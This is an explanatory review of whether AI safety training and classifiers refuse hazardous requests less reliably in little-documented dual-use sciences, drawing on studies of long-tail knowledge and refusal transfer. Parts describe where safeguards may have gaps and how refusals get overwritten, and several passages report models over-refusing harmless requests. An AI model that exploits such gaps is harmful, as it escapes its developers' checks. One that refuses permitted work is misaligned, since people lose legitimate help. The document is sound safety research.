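# Safety training in specialised sciences with little training data and dual-use risk

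## Why might safety training be weaker in sciences that models have read little about?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, summarise articles and write code. Many scientists use assistants that run on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The answers to a small share of scientific questions could help somebody do serious harm, so developers train their models to refuse some requests, which means withholding the substance of what the user asked for.

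Safety training works largely by example, and examples are easier to find in some sciences than in others. A few subjects fill textbooks and web forums, while many small specialities exist mainly in a modest number of little-read papers. Only testing can show whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in those specialities, but the way developers build these systems gives reasons both to worry and to doubt the worry.

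### How a model acquires knowledge and learns to refuse

Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises

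$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. Nobody enters facts by hand. A model picks up chemistry because some chemistry makes the next word of a chemistry paper easier to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months. A subject that seldom comes up contributes few of these adjustments, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, link that rarity to weaker knowledge.

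Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers to sample requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to decline or answer only in part.

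OpenAI's safety training used to teach a yes-or-no decision: comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that replaced it in the company's GPT-5 model. Developers attach the written safety policy to a request, and a model reasons over the policy and answers. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The surviving answers become training examples with the policy text stripped out, so the trained model has to apply the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement stage each answer gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

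$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer that severely breaches policy has $s = 0$, so it gets no reward, however useful it is. In an invented example, a detailed answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$ gets a reward of 0.45, while a more general answer with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.6, so training favours the general one.

The scheme depends on the accuracy of the safety score $s$. If the scoring model fails to detect that an answer about an unfamiliar technique is dangerous, it will give that answer a high score, and training will reinforce the answer when it should discourage it.

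Some developers add safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Staff write rules for what the classifier should catch, develop training data from those rules and train a smaller model on the data. When the classifier flags a request, the request goes to a less capable assistant. The classifier can block a harmless request (a false positive) or miss one it should catch (a false negative), and Anthropic accepts extra false positives as a safety margin.

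Classifiers are a separate layer from the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, and the more permissive version goes to vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", presumably so that the two layers do not fail on the same requests.

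Scarce training data could weaken classifiers too, since they also learn from examples. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the screening system is sometimes less capable than the model it screens, so the model might have learned a subject that its classifier has not. A very broad classifier avoids this problem. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. A classifier for that purpose only has to detect that a request concerns biology, which is much easier than judging a particular procedure.

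### Dual-use knowledge

Blocking a whole science would hinder legitimate research, because most of its hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful to science but could also help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An account of how venom affects circulation is useful to pharmacologists and could, at least in principle, also help a poisoner.

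Wybitul attributes the difficulty to the model not knowing who is asking or for what purpose. The name of the field helps little. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that governance should be based on risk, not on scientific field or terminology alone. Yuan and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no rule makes policy writers choose between refusing all virology questions and allowing dangerous detail.

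*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) defines $\Omega$ as all requests within a topic and $H$ as the harmful subset. The paper studies political persuasion, but the same definitions can be applied to a science. An ideal model refuses everything in $H$ and answers everything else in $\Omega$. A real model's probability of refusal changes gradually across the topic, so it can be too low inside $H$ or too high outside it, which is over-refusal. A model needs training examples from both sides of the boundary to place it well, and a small speciality may offer few of either.

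### Three kinds of scarcity

"Data-sparse" can describe a field with little pretraining text, few safety-training examples, or few tests. These shortages have different causes and remedies, but people often conflate them when arguing about specialised science.

When pretraining includes little text about a science, the model learns less about it and may also be worse at recognising danger in it. *AlphaAlign* (2025) argues that a model's ability to tell harmful from harmless content comes from pretraining text.

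Sciences that are scarce in pretraining text may not be scarce in safety-training examples. OpenAI bases its biology examples on threat scenarios that it curates to cover a broad range of dangerous agents and high-risk workflows. Under this approach, coverage depends on how dangerous the developer judges a subject to be, so an obscure subject can receive far more examples than a well-documented one. A developer can also fix a shortage of safety examples without changing the pretraining text. For *SAFER* (2025), researchers used protein and chemical databases to build about 4,000 science examples, each of which pairs a direct answer with a refusal marked as the better response.

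Shortages can also be unintentional. López-Ávila and colleagues describe a "data-coverage problem" in pipelines where a model writes its own training refusals. If the model fails to produce an acceptable refusal to a harmful request, the pipeline drops that request. The discarded requests may be the hardest ones, which would leave fewer training examples where the model most needs them. Badhe and colleagues describe a related bias towards common subjects in the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

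A shortage of tests limits what anyone can find out about a model, though it doesn't change the model itself. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBench*, note that general safety tests contain few questions that call for scientific knowledge, and those need only basic biology or chemistry. More science tests have since appeared. *SciHazard* (2026) lists five earlier sets that cover between three and seven domains each, and itself covers twelve. Biology is still a single domain in these counts, and an average score for biology can hide much about how a model performs in one of its smaller branches.

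### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a safety-trained model is less likely to refuse a hazardous request from a field with little training data than a comparable request from a well-covered field. Two requests are comparable if good answers to them would do equal harm, they reveal equally little about the asker's purpose, and the developer's policy equally forbids both.

Safety training might be weaker in these sciences for two reasons, and either could be true without the other. Models might refuse harmful requests less reliably as pretraining text about a science gets scarcer, even with the same number of safety examples, or as safety examples get scarcer, even with the same amount of pretraining text. Neither reason involves a shortage of tests, though such a shortage may explain why nobody has noticed a weakness.

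There are decent reasons to expect safety training to be weaker in these sciences. According to *AlphaAlign*, fine-tuning often teaches brittle rules that match keywords, and a small field's technical vocabulary may contain few of those keywords. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even a model trained on a perfect signal may not behave well in every unseen context. Caution may also generalise less well than skill. According to the theory in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), a model that imitates a safe teacher has more trouble with new tasks than one that imitates an unsafe teacher, even when both teachers are about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks.

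However, models may not need separate safety training for every speciality, because pretraining text already contains a great deal about harm in general. The developer xAI, in a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), writes that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data". This is a company's claim about its own products, and it concerns malicious requests, whereas the hard dual-use cases show no malice. Still, it suggests that refusal does not depend wholly on training in each field. Badhe and colleagues point out that post-training can also lead models to refuse obscure but harmless questions, which runs against the hypothesis. If that effect dominates, models are too cautious in small fields.

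### Knowing the subject and recognising the hazard

A model can only provide dangerous information that it has, so weaker refusal does not necessarily mean greater risk. Here, a model "knows" a subject if it can give accurate, usable answers about it, and "recognises" the hazard if it can tell that a request is dangerous.

| | Recognises the hazard | Misses the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the subject** | Could help, and can decline | Gives capable, unguarded help |
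| **Does not know the subject** | Declines to give what it could not have supplied | Tries to help, and gives a wrong or empty answer |

Developers want a model to know the subject and recognise its hazards, but recognising a hazard does not guarantee that the model will refuse. *R1-ACT* (2025) argues that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can have the relevant safety knowledge and fail to use it while they reason. More safety examples from an obscure field might do little to fix this failure, because the model can already recognise the hazard.

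A model can recognise a hazard in a subject it does not know, for instance when the asker states a harmful purpose. Its refusal then looks like a success but prevents very little. A model that neither knows the subject nor recognises the hazard tends to give a fluent but false answer. Following that answer might harm a reader, but it gives a would-be attacker little help. This case also makes safety harder to measure because, as Jiang and colleagues recognise in building their test, a model that produces no harmful answer may have refused or may lack the knowledge.

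Only a model that knows the subject and misses the hazard gives capable, unguarded help. Scarcity pushes the chance of that in both directions. Let $k$ be the chance that the model knows enough to help, and $m$ the chance that it misses the hazard when it does know enough. If recognition always led to refusal, the chance of capable, unguarded help would be

$$k \cdot m$$

Scarce training data lowers $k$ and, if the hypothesis is right, raises $m$. Suppose a familiar science has $k = 0.9$ and $m = 0.05$, for a product of 0.045. A moderately obscure one with $k = 0.5$ and $m = 0.2$ has a product of 0.10, and a very obscure one with $k = 0.1$ and $m = 0.4$ falls back to 0.04. These numbers are invented, and others would give a steady rise or a steady fall, so argument alone cannot settle the net effect.

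The table can help identify fields where safety training may be weak. Models may learn a field's methods and its dangers from different texts. Specialists describe their methods to one another with little comment on misuse, while warnings about misuse appear in policy documents, regulations and the news. A model could therefore be competent in a field but fail to recognise its dangers if the technical literature is solid and public discussion of the risks is sparse. An assistant with web search may also look up what it didn't learn in pretraining, so its lack of knowledge protects less than the table implies, unless the search also finds the warnings.

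### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that safety training is weaker in these sciences would be a model that refuses fewer hazardous requests in fields it has read less about, but still answers harmless questions in those fields correctly. The hazardous requests would need to be matched across fields for severity and for how much they reveal about purpose. The correct answers matter as much as the lower refusal rate, because they indicate that the model can give real help rather than confident nonsense. An experiment could go further by adding safety examples from one neglected field without changing pretraining. If the model then refused more hazardous requests in that field and still answered harmless ones, a shortage of safety examples would be the likely cause of the earlier weakness. If it refused more requests of every kind, the result would show only that it had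 become more cautious overall.

Equal refusal rates across matched fields would count against the hypothesis. So would differences that do not follow the scarcity of training data, such as weak refusals in a heavily documented science. More refusals of harmless questions in obscure fields would favour the opposite view, that models are more cautious there. If models rarely refused in fields with little training data but mostly gave wrong answers, refusal might still be weaker there, but there would be less reason to think the danger was greater.

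Some comparisons are weak evidence either way. A test of a finished product counts both the model's own refusals and requests blocked by the product's classifiers, so a strong result may have nothing to do with safety training. A developer may also deliberately allow more in a field it considers less dangerous, and the lower refusal rate would then reflect that decision rather than weaker safety training.

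## How does a model's knowledge depend on how often a subject appears in its training text?

The worry about safety training in small sciences rests partly on the assumption that models know less about subjects that seldom appear in their pretraining text. Researchers have tested this many times, at first with trivia questions and later with questions from biology and medicine. The assumption held strongly for the models of 2022 but holds less well for current models, and how well it holds depends on the kind of fact.

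Long-tail knowledge means the many facts that each appear only rarely in training text. They form the long tail of a graph that ranks facts by how often they appear. Badhe and colleagues describe two reasons that models learn these facts poorly in pretraining. Later text on common subjects can overwrite the few adjustments that a rare fact makes to the model's weights. Training also rewards a good prediction of the next word whether or not the model has learned the fact behind it. In their example, a model can do well on average by predicting that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, without learning anything about that person.

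### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how many pretraining documents could have taught a model the answer to a given question. Much of the later work builds on this paper. The text ran to hundreds of gigabytes, too much to read, so they used an entity linker, which is software that tags the people, places and things a document mentions. They ran it on five large text collections and on the questions and answers in two public quiz sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For a question asking in which city the poet Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence as relevant.

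The count of relevant documents is a rough measure. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. Simpler counts did worse. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer correlated with accuracy. For a specialised science, this suggests that a model could read a great deal about an organism and still not learn a particular fact about it.

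The researchers then put the questions to models whose training text is public, without giving them reference material. These included the BLOOM family, whose largest model has 176 billion parameters (weights). In every model tested, accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training text.

The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of questions with 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of questions with 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by about 30 percentage points over a thousandfold increase in documents, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate is constant, five times as much text about a fact with 10 relevant documents would raise accuracy only to about 32%. If the hand check holds at both ends of the scale, only about three of the 10 documents state the answer, compared with about 3,300 of the 10,000.

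People who could see the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This is evidence that rare questions aren't simply harder.

To test causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on one of the collections. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, which removed about 30% of the text, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents produce the knowledge. The two models hardly differed on rare facts, because the first had seldom answered those questions correctly either. The experiment is therefore least informative about rare facts, which matter most here. Developers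 have since adopted the idea to remove hazardous science from training data.

More data of the same kind did not look like a promising remedy. The collections came from different sources but covered the same facts to much the same degree, with rank correlations between their document counts ranging from 0.87 to 0.97. A developer who gathers another large web crawl will mostly get more text about subjects the first crawl already covered.

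Larger models did know more. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the logarithm of model size. The slope was shallow, though. By extrapolation, a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on these questions. (The paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$; either number is far larger than any model in the studies described here.)

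Retrieval, giving the model relevant text along with the question, worked much better. When the researchers supplied the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts, and the models now did best on the rarest questions, as people had. Supplying the right passage was equivalent to having a perfect search engine, but an ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also helped at every level of rarity, although it was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts.

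### How far the pattern holds in current models

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models, some very recent, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether each reference existed, and another model judged whether it was relevant. Smith co-founded the checking service, but the other authors tested it against human reviewers and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real. The researchers used the number of scholarly works on each topic in OpenAlex, a public index, as a stand-in for the topic's frequency in training text. Of the 38 models, 37 tended to give better references on topics with more works.

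For 16 open-weight models from four families, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (in billions, to judge by the constants), $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two coefficients show how size trades off against frequency. Since $1.48/0.46 \approx 3.2$, a model ten times as large makes up for a literature about $10^{3.2}$, or 1,600, times smaller. This is a strong reason to expect large models to know something about small fields. It is also only a correlation, and the formula explains about 60% of the variation.

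Even the largest model with a known parameter count, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored much lower on a topic with few works: 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The authors estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many, to reach 0.90 on the second topic. However, to get full marks on that topic from those works alone, a model must recite the authors, year and title of nearly a third of them. Many competent specialists could not do that for their own field, so the score probably understates what the model knows about the subject.

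Unlike earlier studies, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between questions a model gets wrong because it never stored the fact and those it gets wrong because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first showed each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. If the model could then supply the fact, they counted it as stored. They then asked about the same fact without the surrounding text, in different wordings and from both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there).

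The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning before the answer, failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. The results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro show where rarity still lowers performance. The last row adds the reported gains from reasoning to the row above it.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
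|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with reasoning, if stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The 2022 extrapolation looks too pessimistic by these figures, although the two studies used different questions. The results also mean that a single question can understate what a model has learned, since the model may fail to recall a fact when asked one way and succeed when asked another. However, developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in pretraining, including its little-viewed pages. A result that appears only in three specialist papers is much rarer than anything in this test.

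### Evidence from scientific questions

Every science has a long tail of rarely studied subjects. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* finds that a small subset of human genes gets a disproportionate share of research attention. The neglected genes tend to be active at lower levels and in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to study with standard methods. A model trained on this literature could therefore know far more about some genes than others.

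In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know more about well-studied genes than little-studied ones. They built questions about more than 190,000 human genes from curated databases and put a sample to 27 models. They used genes with provisional names, which typically have very few papers, to represent little-studied genes. Models were substantially more accurate on the well-studied genes. They recognise that part of the gap may come from the names, because an established name often hints at what the gene does, while a provisional one is little more than a serial number.

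Extra training on biomedical text did not consistently close such gaps. Google's MedGemma, a medical version of its Gemma 3 model, scored 41 overall against 48 for the general model of the same size. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical papers and clinical notes contain little of the detailed, structured information about genes needed to answer the questions. If they are right, a model can be trained on a lot of text from the relevant science and still not learn the facts it needs.

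*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) gives the clearest scientific example of knowledge depending on exposure. Biologists and doctors keep standard vocabularies in which every term has a code. For example, the code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. A model cannot work out a code from the term's meaning, so it must have seen the two together or guess correctly by chance. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of about 19,000 terms for symptoms and other traits and 4,000 terms for parts of cells. Overall accuracy was about 9% and 17% respectively. Among terms that nobody had used to annotate a disease or a protein, it was 0.3% and 0.4%.

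The score was lower for symptom terms than for cell terms, even though symptom terms appear far more often in the biomedical literature, on average about 31,000 times each compared with 4,000. The codes for symptoms appear much less often than the codes for cells, about once compared with ten times. Accuracy was higher where the codes were more common, which fits the earlier finding about Dante and Florence. These models are now old, and current ones may do better, but there is no obvious way to work out an arbitrary number by reasoning.

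Medical studies suggest the same pattern. *Fact or Guesswork? (2025)*, which tests simple medical judgements, attributes models' poor performance in their worst categories mainly to rare conditions and rare drugs. In *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, models ranked candidate genes by how likely they were to cause a patient's disease. They tended to rank the correct gene higher if it had more entries in ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when given the relevant signs. Since the models had this information, their failures involved more than recall of isolated facts.

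### Why models can still outscore specialists

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first beat its biology experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed its expert baseline by up to 60%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are simply ignorant of specialised science. The institute wrote more than 280 questions for each of biology and chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

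Those results cover models released up to October 2025, and the lead has probably grown since. In April 2026 SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risk, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they exceeded every expert score on its fixed sets of expert-level biology and biosecurity questions.

If the 60% in the expert comparison is a proportion of the baseline, as the institute's chart suggests, the best biology score is about 61%, so models still miss many of the questions. PhD holders know their own speciality far better than the rest of biology, so a model can beat most of them on a broad set of questions and still know less than each of them does about their speciality. The institute has not published scores for branches of biology, so weak ones may go unnoticed. Badhe and colleagues give a similar example of a medical imaging system that has high overall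 accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives.

Even so, models probably wouldn't do this well if they knew only heavily documented science. Scale is part of the explanation. Calderon and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 models failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts at one billion parameters, but only 23% at 27 billion. Larger models also recall less-cited papers. In the references test, the papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

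The number of papers in a field is also a poor guide to how often its facts recur. Smith and colleagues assume that additional papers on a topic usually add new facts more than they repeat old ones. If the papers in a small field all restate the same core methods, a model could therefore get more practice on those methods than on any one finding from a large, varied field.

Small fields also rely heavily on knowledge from larger ones. A specialist in an obscure soil bacterium uses much the same genetics and statistics as other microbiologists, and a model can learn both from better-documented organisms. Hier and colleagues note that models can infer the meaning of rare terms from context even when they cannot supply the code. Badhe and colleagues describe models that do well on standard bar examinations but invent answers about local statutes. These models can apply general legal principles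 to unfamiliar cases but lack the local details. I expect the same in science, although none of these studies tests this cleanly.

Reasoning before answering mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored, though it may sometimes let the model deduce facts it never learned. In the Wikipedia study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The gain was largest for rare facts.

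An assistant with search does not need to have learned the subject. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI agents could locate entries in online biological databases from general instructions that did not name them, though the agents still struggled to combine the results correctly. But when Huang and colleagues gave models abstracts of relevant papers, the models produced fewer valid functional labels for genes and more unsupported ones. Scores for written summaries were mixed, partly because the marking penalised details that came from the abstracts but were missing from a short reference summary. Search can also change behaviour, since research agents that have it tend to refuse less often.

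### Knowledge is not refusal

None of these studies set out to measure refusal, and their methods mostly obscure it. Calderon and colleagues exclude unattempted questions from their accuracy scores. SecureBio ran its tests with biological content filtering switched off, so its scores measure what the model could answer, not what a customer would receive. Smith and colleagues recorded one refusal among 912 pairings of model and topic, when GPT-5 Nano declined to list references on biometric voter registration. These tests could give identical scores to a model that refuses every hazardous question in a field and one that refuses none.

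The results bear on $k$, the chance that a model knows enough to help, but give no estimate of $m$, the chance that it misses the hazard. For a large current model in a small science, $k$ is probably higher than a count of papers would suggest, particularly for general methods, and search can raise it further. It is likely to stay low for isolated facts that appear in very few documents. As $k$ rises, a developer can rely less on the model's ignorance of a small field, and safety depends more on whether safety training extends to that field.

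## Does safety training carry over to subjects it did not cover?

Developers cannot write training examples for every hazardous technique in every branch of science, so they rely on safety training in some subjects carrying over to others. It does carry over, sometimes to very different subjects. But when a model starts refusing more requests in a new subject, it may be identifying the hazardous ones or just refusing more often in every subject.

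### What a model could learn from examples of refusal

If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests about explosives, computer viruses and a few well-known pathogens, and to answer harmless questions about the same subjects, the model could learn any of several rules that fit those examples. It could learn a general notion of harm, and decline whenever it can tell that an answer would help someone hurt people. It could learn a set of topics and take care only with those. Or it could learn surface features that the harmful examples happened to share, such as alarming words. These rules would work equally well on the training subjects but lead to different responses in a science the training left out.

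| What the model learned | Hazardous requests in the uncovered science | Harmless questions in the uncovered science |
|---|---|---|
| A general notion of harm | Refuses if it understands the danger | Answers |
| A set of topics | Answers, unless the science resembles a covered topic | Answers |
| Surface features of requests | Refuses only if the wording resembles the training examples | Refuses if the wording happens to sound alarming |

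If a model's safety behaviour is weak in a particular science, the remedy depends on what the model learned from safety training. A model that learned a general notion of harm needs to know more about the dangers of that science, while a model that learned a set of harmful topics needs safety examples from it.

Training examples alone do not determine which rule a model learns. In one experiment, Anthropic taught models different reasons for the same cheese preferences, then trained them on identical examples of those preferences. The models later showed different values when they made choices about art, transport and literature. Two developers could therefore train on the same refusals and get models that behave differently in a science that the training did not cover.

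### Signs of a shared notion of harm

Some researchers look for a general notion of harm in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Park, Jeong and colleagues studied three small open-weight models and 11 categories of harm in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026). They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics and took the average difference in activations as the model's signal for each category. They computed a general signal from all the categories, removed it from each category's signal, and added what remained to the activations for harmless instructions.

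For some categories, the remainders carried little more than the topic. But the remainders for hate and harassment and for adult content also carried information about harm, since they made all three models classify many more harmless instructions as harmful. The models therefore seem to have a general representation of harm, plus something extra for certain topics. None of the 11 categories is a science, so the study cannot show whether a model would use the general representation or something topic-specific in the sciences.

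Larger increases in how often a model judged requests harmful also did not always come with more refusals. In one model, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the rate of judging requests harmful by 61 percentage points but produced refusals 1% of the time, while the remainder for illegal activity raised that rate by 5 points and produced refusals 7% of the time.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found another shared component. They identified the weights that contributed most to harmful answers in one category, such as malware, and set them to zero. This changed at most about one weight in 100,000, yet harmful answers also fell substantially in unrelated categories such as hate speech. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

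Safety training that acts on these shared weights could therefore affect many subjects at once. These weights were much more clearly separated from the rest in safety-trained models. However, the altered models refused harmless questions about personal finance more often, a subject close to ones they had learned to refuse. Orgad and colleagues expected this side effect if the mechanism is closely tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse. The mechanism may not be tied in this way to a little-known science.

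### Refusals carry over between general tests

Behavioural experiments give more direct evidence of transfer. In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a detector that reads a model's activations and switches on a refusal component when it predicts a harmful answer. They tested the system on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests spanning 45 categories of harm. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, complied with 58% of the requests. Training the refusal component only on harmful requests from another collection, TrustLLM, reduced this to 30%. Training it on SORRY-Bench itself reduced compliance to 13%, and training it on both collections reduced it to 7%.

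Refusal clearly carried over to requests from outside the training set, though more examples from the tested collection helped a good deal. Broader training data also seemed to help, since the component trained on SORRY-Bench did slightly better on TrustLLM than the one trained on TrustLLM itself. But both collections cover general kinds of misconduct, so they probably overlap with each other far more than either does with a specialised science.

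The detector was least accurate on environmental crimes, financial advice and the promotion of religion. Han and colleagues suggest that the detector does not treat these topics as sensitive, or that the topics could be rare in pretraining text. The first explanation is more convincing, because rarity seems unlikely for finance and religion, which are common subjects on the web. If it is right, a model can be trained on a lot of text about a subject and still not learn when a request about it counts as harmful.

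### The boundary study, and why its transfer may be caution

*Safety for Whom?*, the political persuasion study whose definitions appeared earlier, provides the most striking case of transfer. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse requests for political manipulation, with no safety examples from any other subject. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three collections of harmful requests, covering many subjects, fell from 0.2626 to 0.0014.

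The same model also refused far more safe requests. XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, includes 250 safe requests that contain words or topics associated with harm, and the model's refusal rate on them rose from 2% to 74%. The model may have given fewer unsafe answers on the broad collections because it learned a general notion of harm, or because it learned to refuse anything that looks risky. Tests made up only of harmful requests cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict refusals.

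The model was still more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one that sounded bad. If it had refused 74% of harmful requests regardless of content, the unsafe rate would have fallen only to about 0.07, but it fell much further. However, the harmful requests probably also sounded worse, so a rule based on surface features could produce the same result.

The researchers' results after adding harmless requests to the training are more revealing. The table also includes their comparison with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trained the same model on many kinds of harmful requests.

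| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsafe answers on the broad collections | Safe XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Political refusals only | 0.1% | 74.0% |
| Political refusals and general harmless requests | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Harmful requests of many kinds (ThinkSafe) | 5.6% | 1.2% |

Adding harmless requests to the training almost eliminated over-refusal, but it also removed most of the transfer. The unsafe rate was only about a fifth below its starting point, even though the model still refused 76% of harmful political requests. Most of the apparent transfer therefore looks like general caution. The evidence is not conclusive, because the added training kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests, which may also have weakened its refusal of harmful ones.

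The ThinkSafe result suggests that covering more subjects lets a model refuse harmful requests without refusing as many harmless ones. The comparison is only a rough one, because ThinkSafe's recipe also differed in other ways and López-Ávila and colleagues did not confirm that the test requests were identical.

Training a model to separate safe from harmful requests in one subject also seems to help little in others. The researchers wrote pairs of requests about the same political subject, one asking for facts and the other for manipulation. In one comparison, training on the factual requests cut wrongful refusals of new factual requests from 53% to 5%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13%, and the unsafe rate on the broad collections hardly changed. If science works the same way, a model that has learned to separate safe from dangerous questions in virology may need new examples to do so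 in a neighbouring field. The study tested one subject and mostly one small model, so this is a guess, but developers could check it by writing similar pairs for two sciences and training on only one.

### New languages and new settings

Sciences with little training data can be compared to languages with little text. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), researchers gave models safety training only in languages with plentiful text, then tested them in others. On one test, harmful requests succeeded 1.2% of the time with Gemma-2-9B and 5.9% with Qwen3-8B. On another, they succeeded 23.4% of the time with Qwen3-8B. The researchers concluded that safety training provides knowledge useful in other languages, but that it does not transfer reliably without some examples in those languages. The comparison with science is imperfect because a new science involves different dangers, rather than the same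 dangers in different words.

Safety training can also fail to carry over when the model's task changes. According to *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), models that refuse a harmful request in conversation do not always refuse it when they control a robot, although the study used only one wording for each task. Research on attacks has also found that safety training often does not carry over to forms of request it did not cover.

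One result that does involve science is more encouraging. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes an automatic method for repairing models that lose their safeguards during specialist training. The method still largely worked on biomedical and chemistry models when the researchers left such models out of its training. However, "biomedical" and "chemistry" describe what the models were trained on, not the subjects of the harmful requests.

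### Formulaic refusals are easy to overwrite

Even if a model learns to refuse harmful requests in a new subject, it may stop refusing them after further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that many refusals are a narrow habit with little connection to the request. They gave 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions to two safety-trained models. The most common opening phrase appeared in about 1% of answers to ordinary instructions but more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful instructions began with the same words.

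To see what a model learns from such refusals, the researchers paired harmful requests with three kinds of response: a stock refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, and a natural response written for each request. The model learned the stock refusal and the unrelated sentence in much the same way. Within about 100 training steps, it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful requests it had not seen.

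They also measured the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly a training example changes the model's weights. It was 59 for the stock refusal, 54 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, 26 for a fixed refusal that included an explanation, and 7 for natural responses. Training on the stock refusal therefore pushed the model strongly towards text it would not normally produce, much as training on an arbitrary sentence did.

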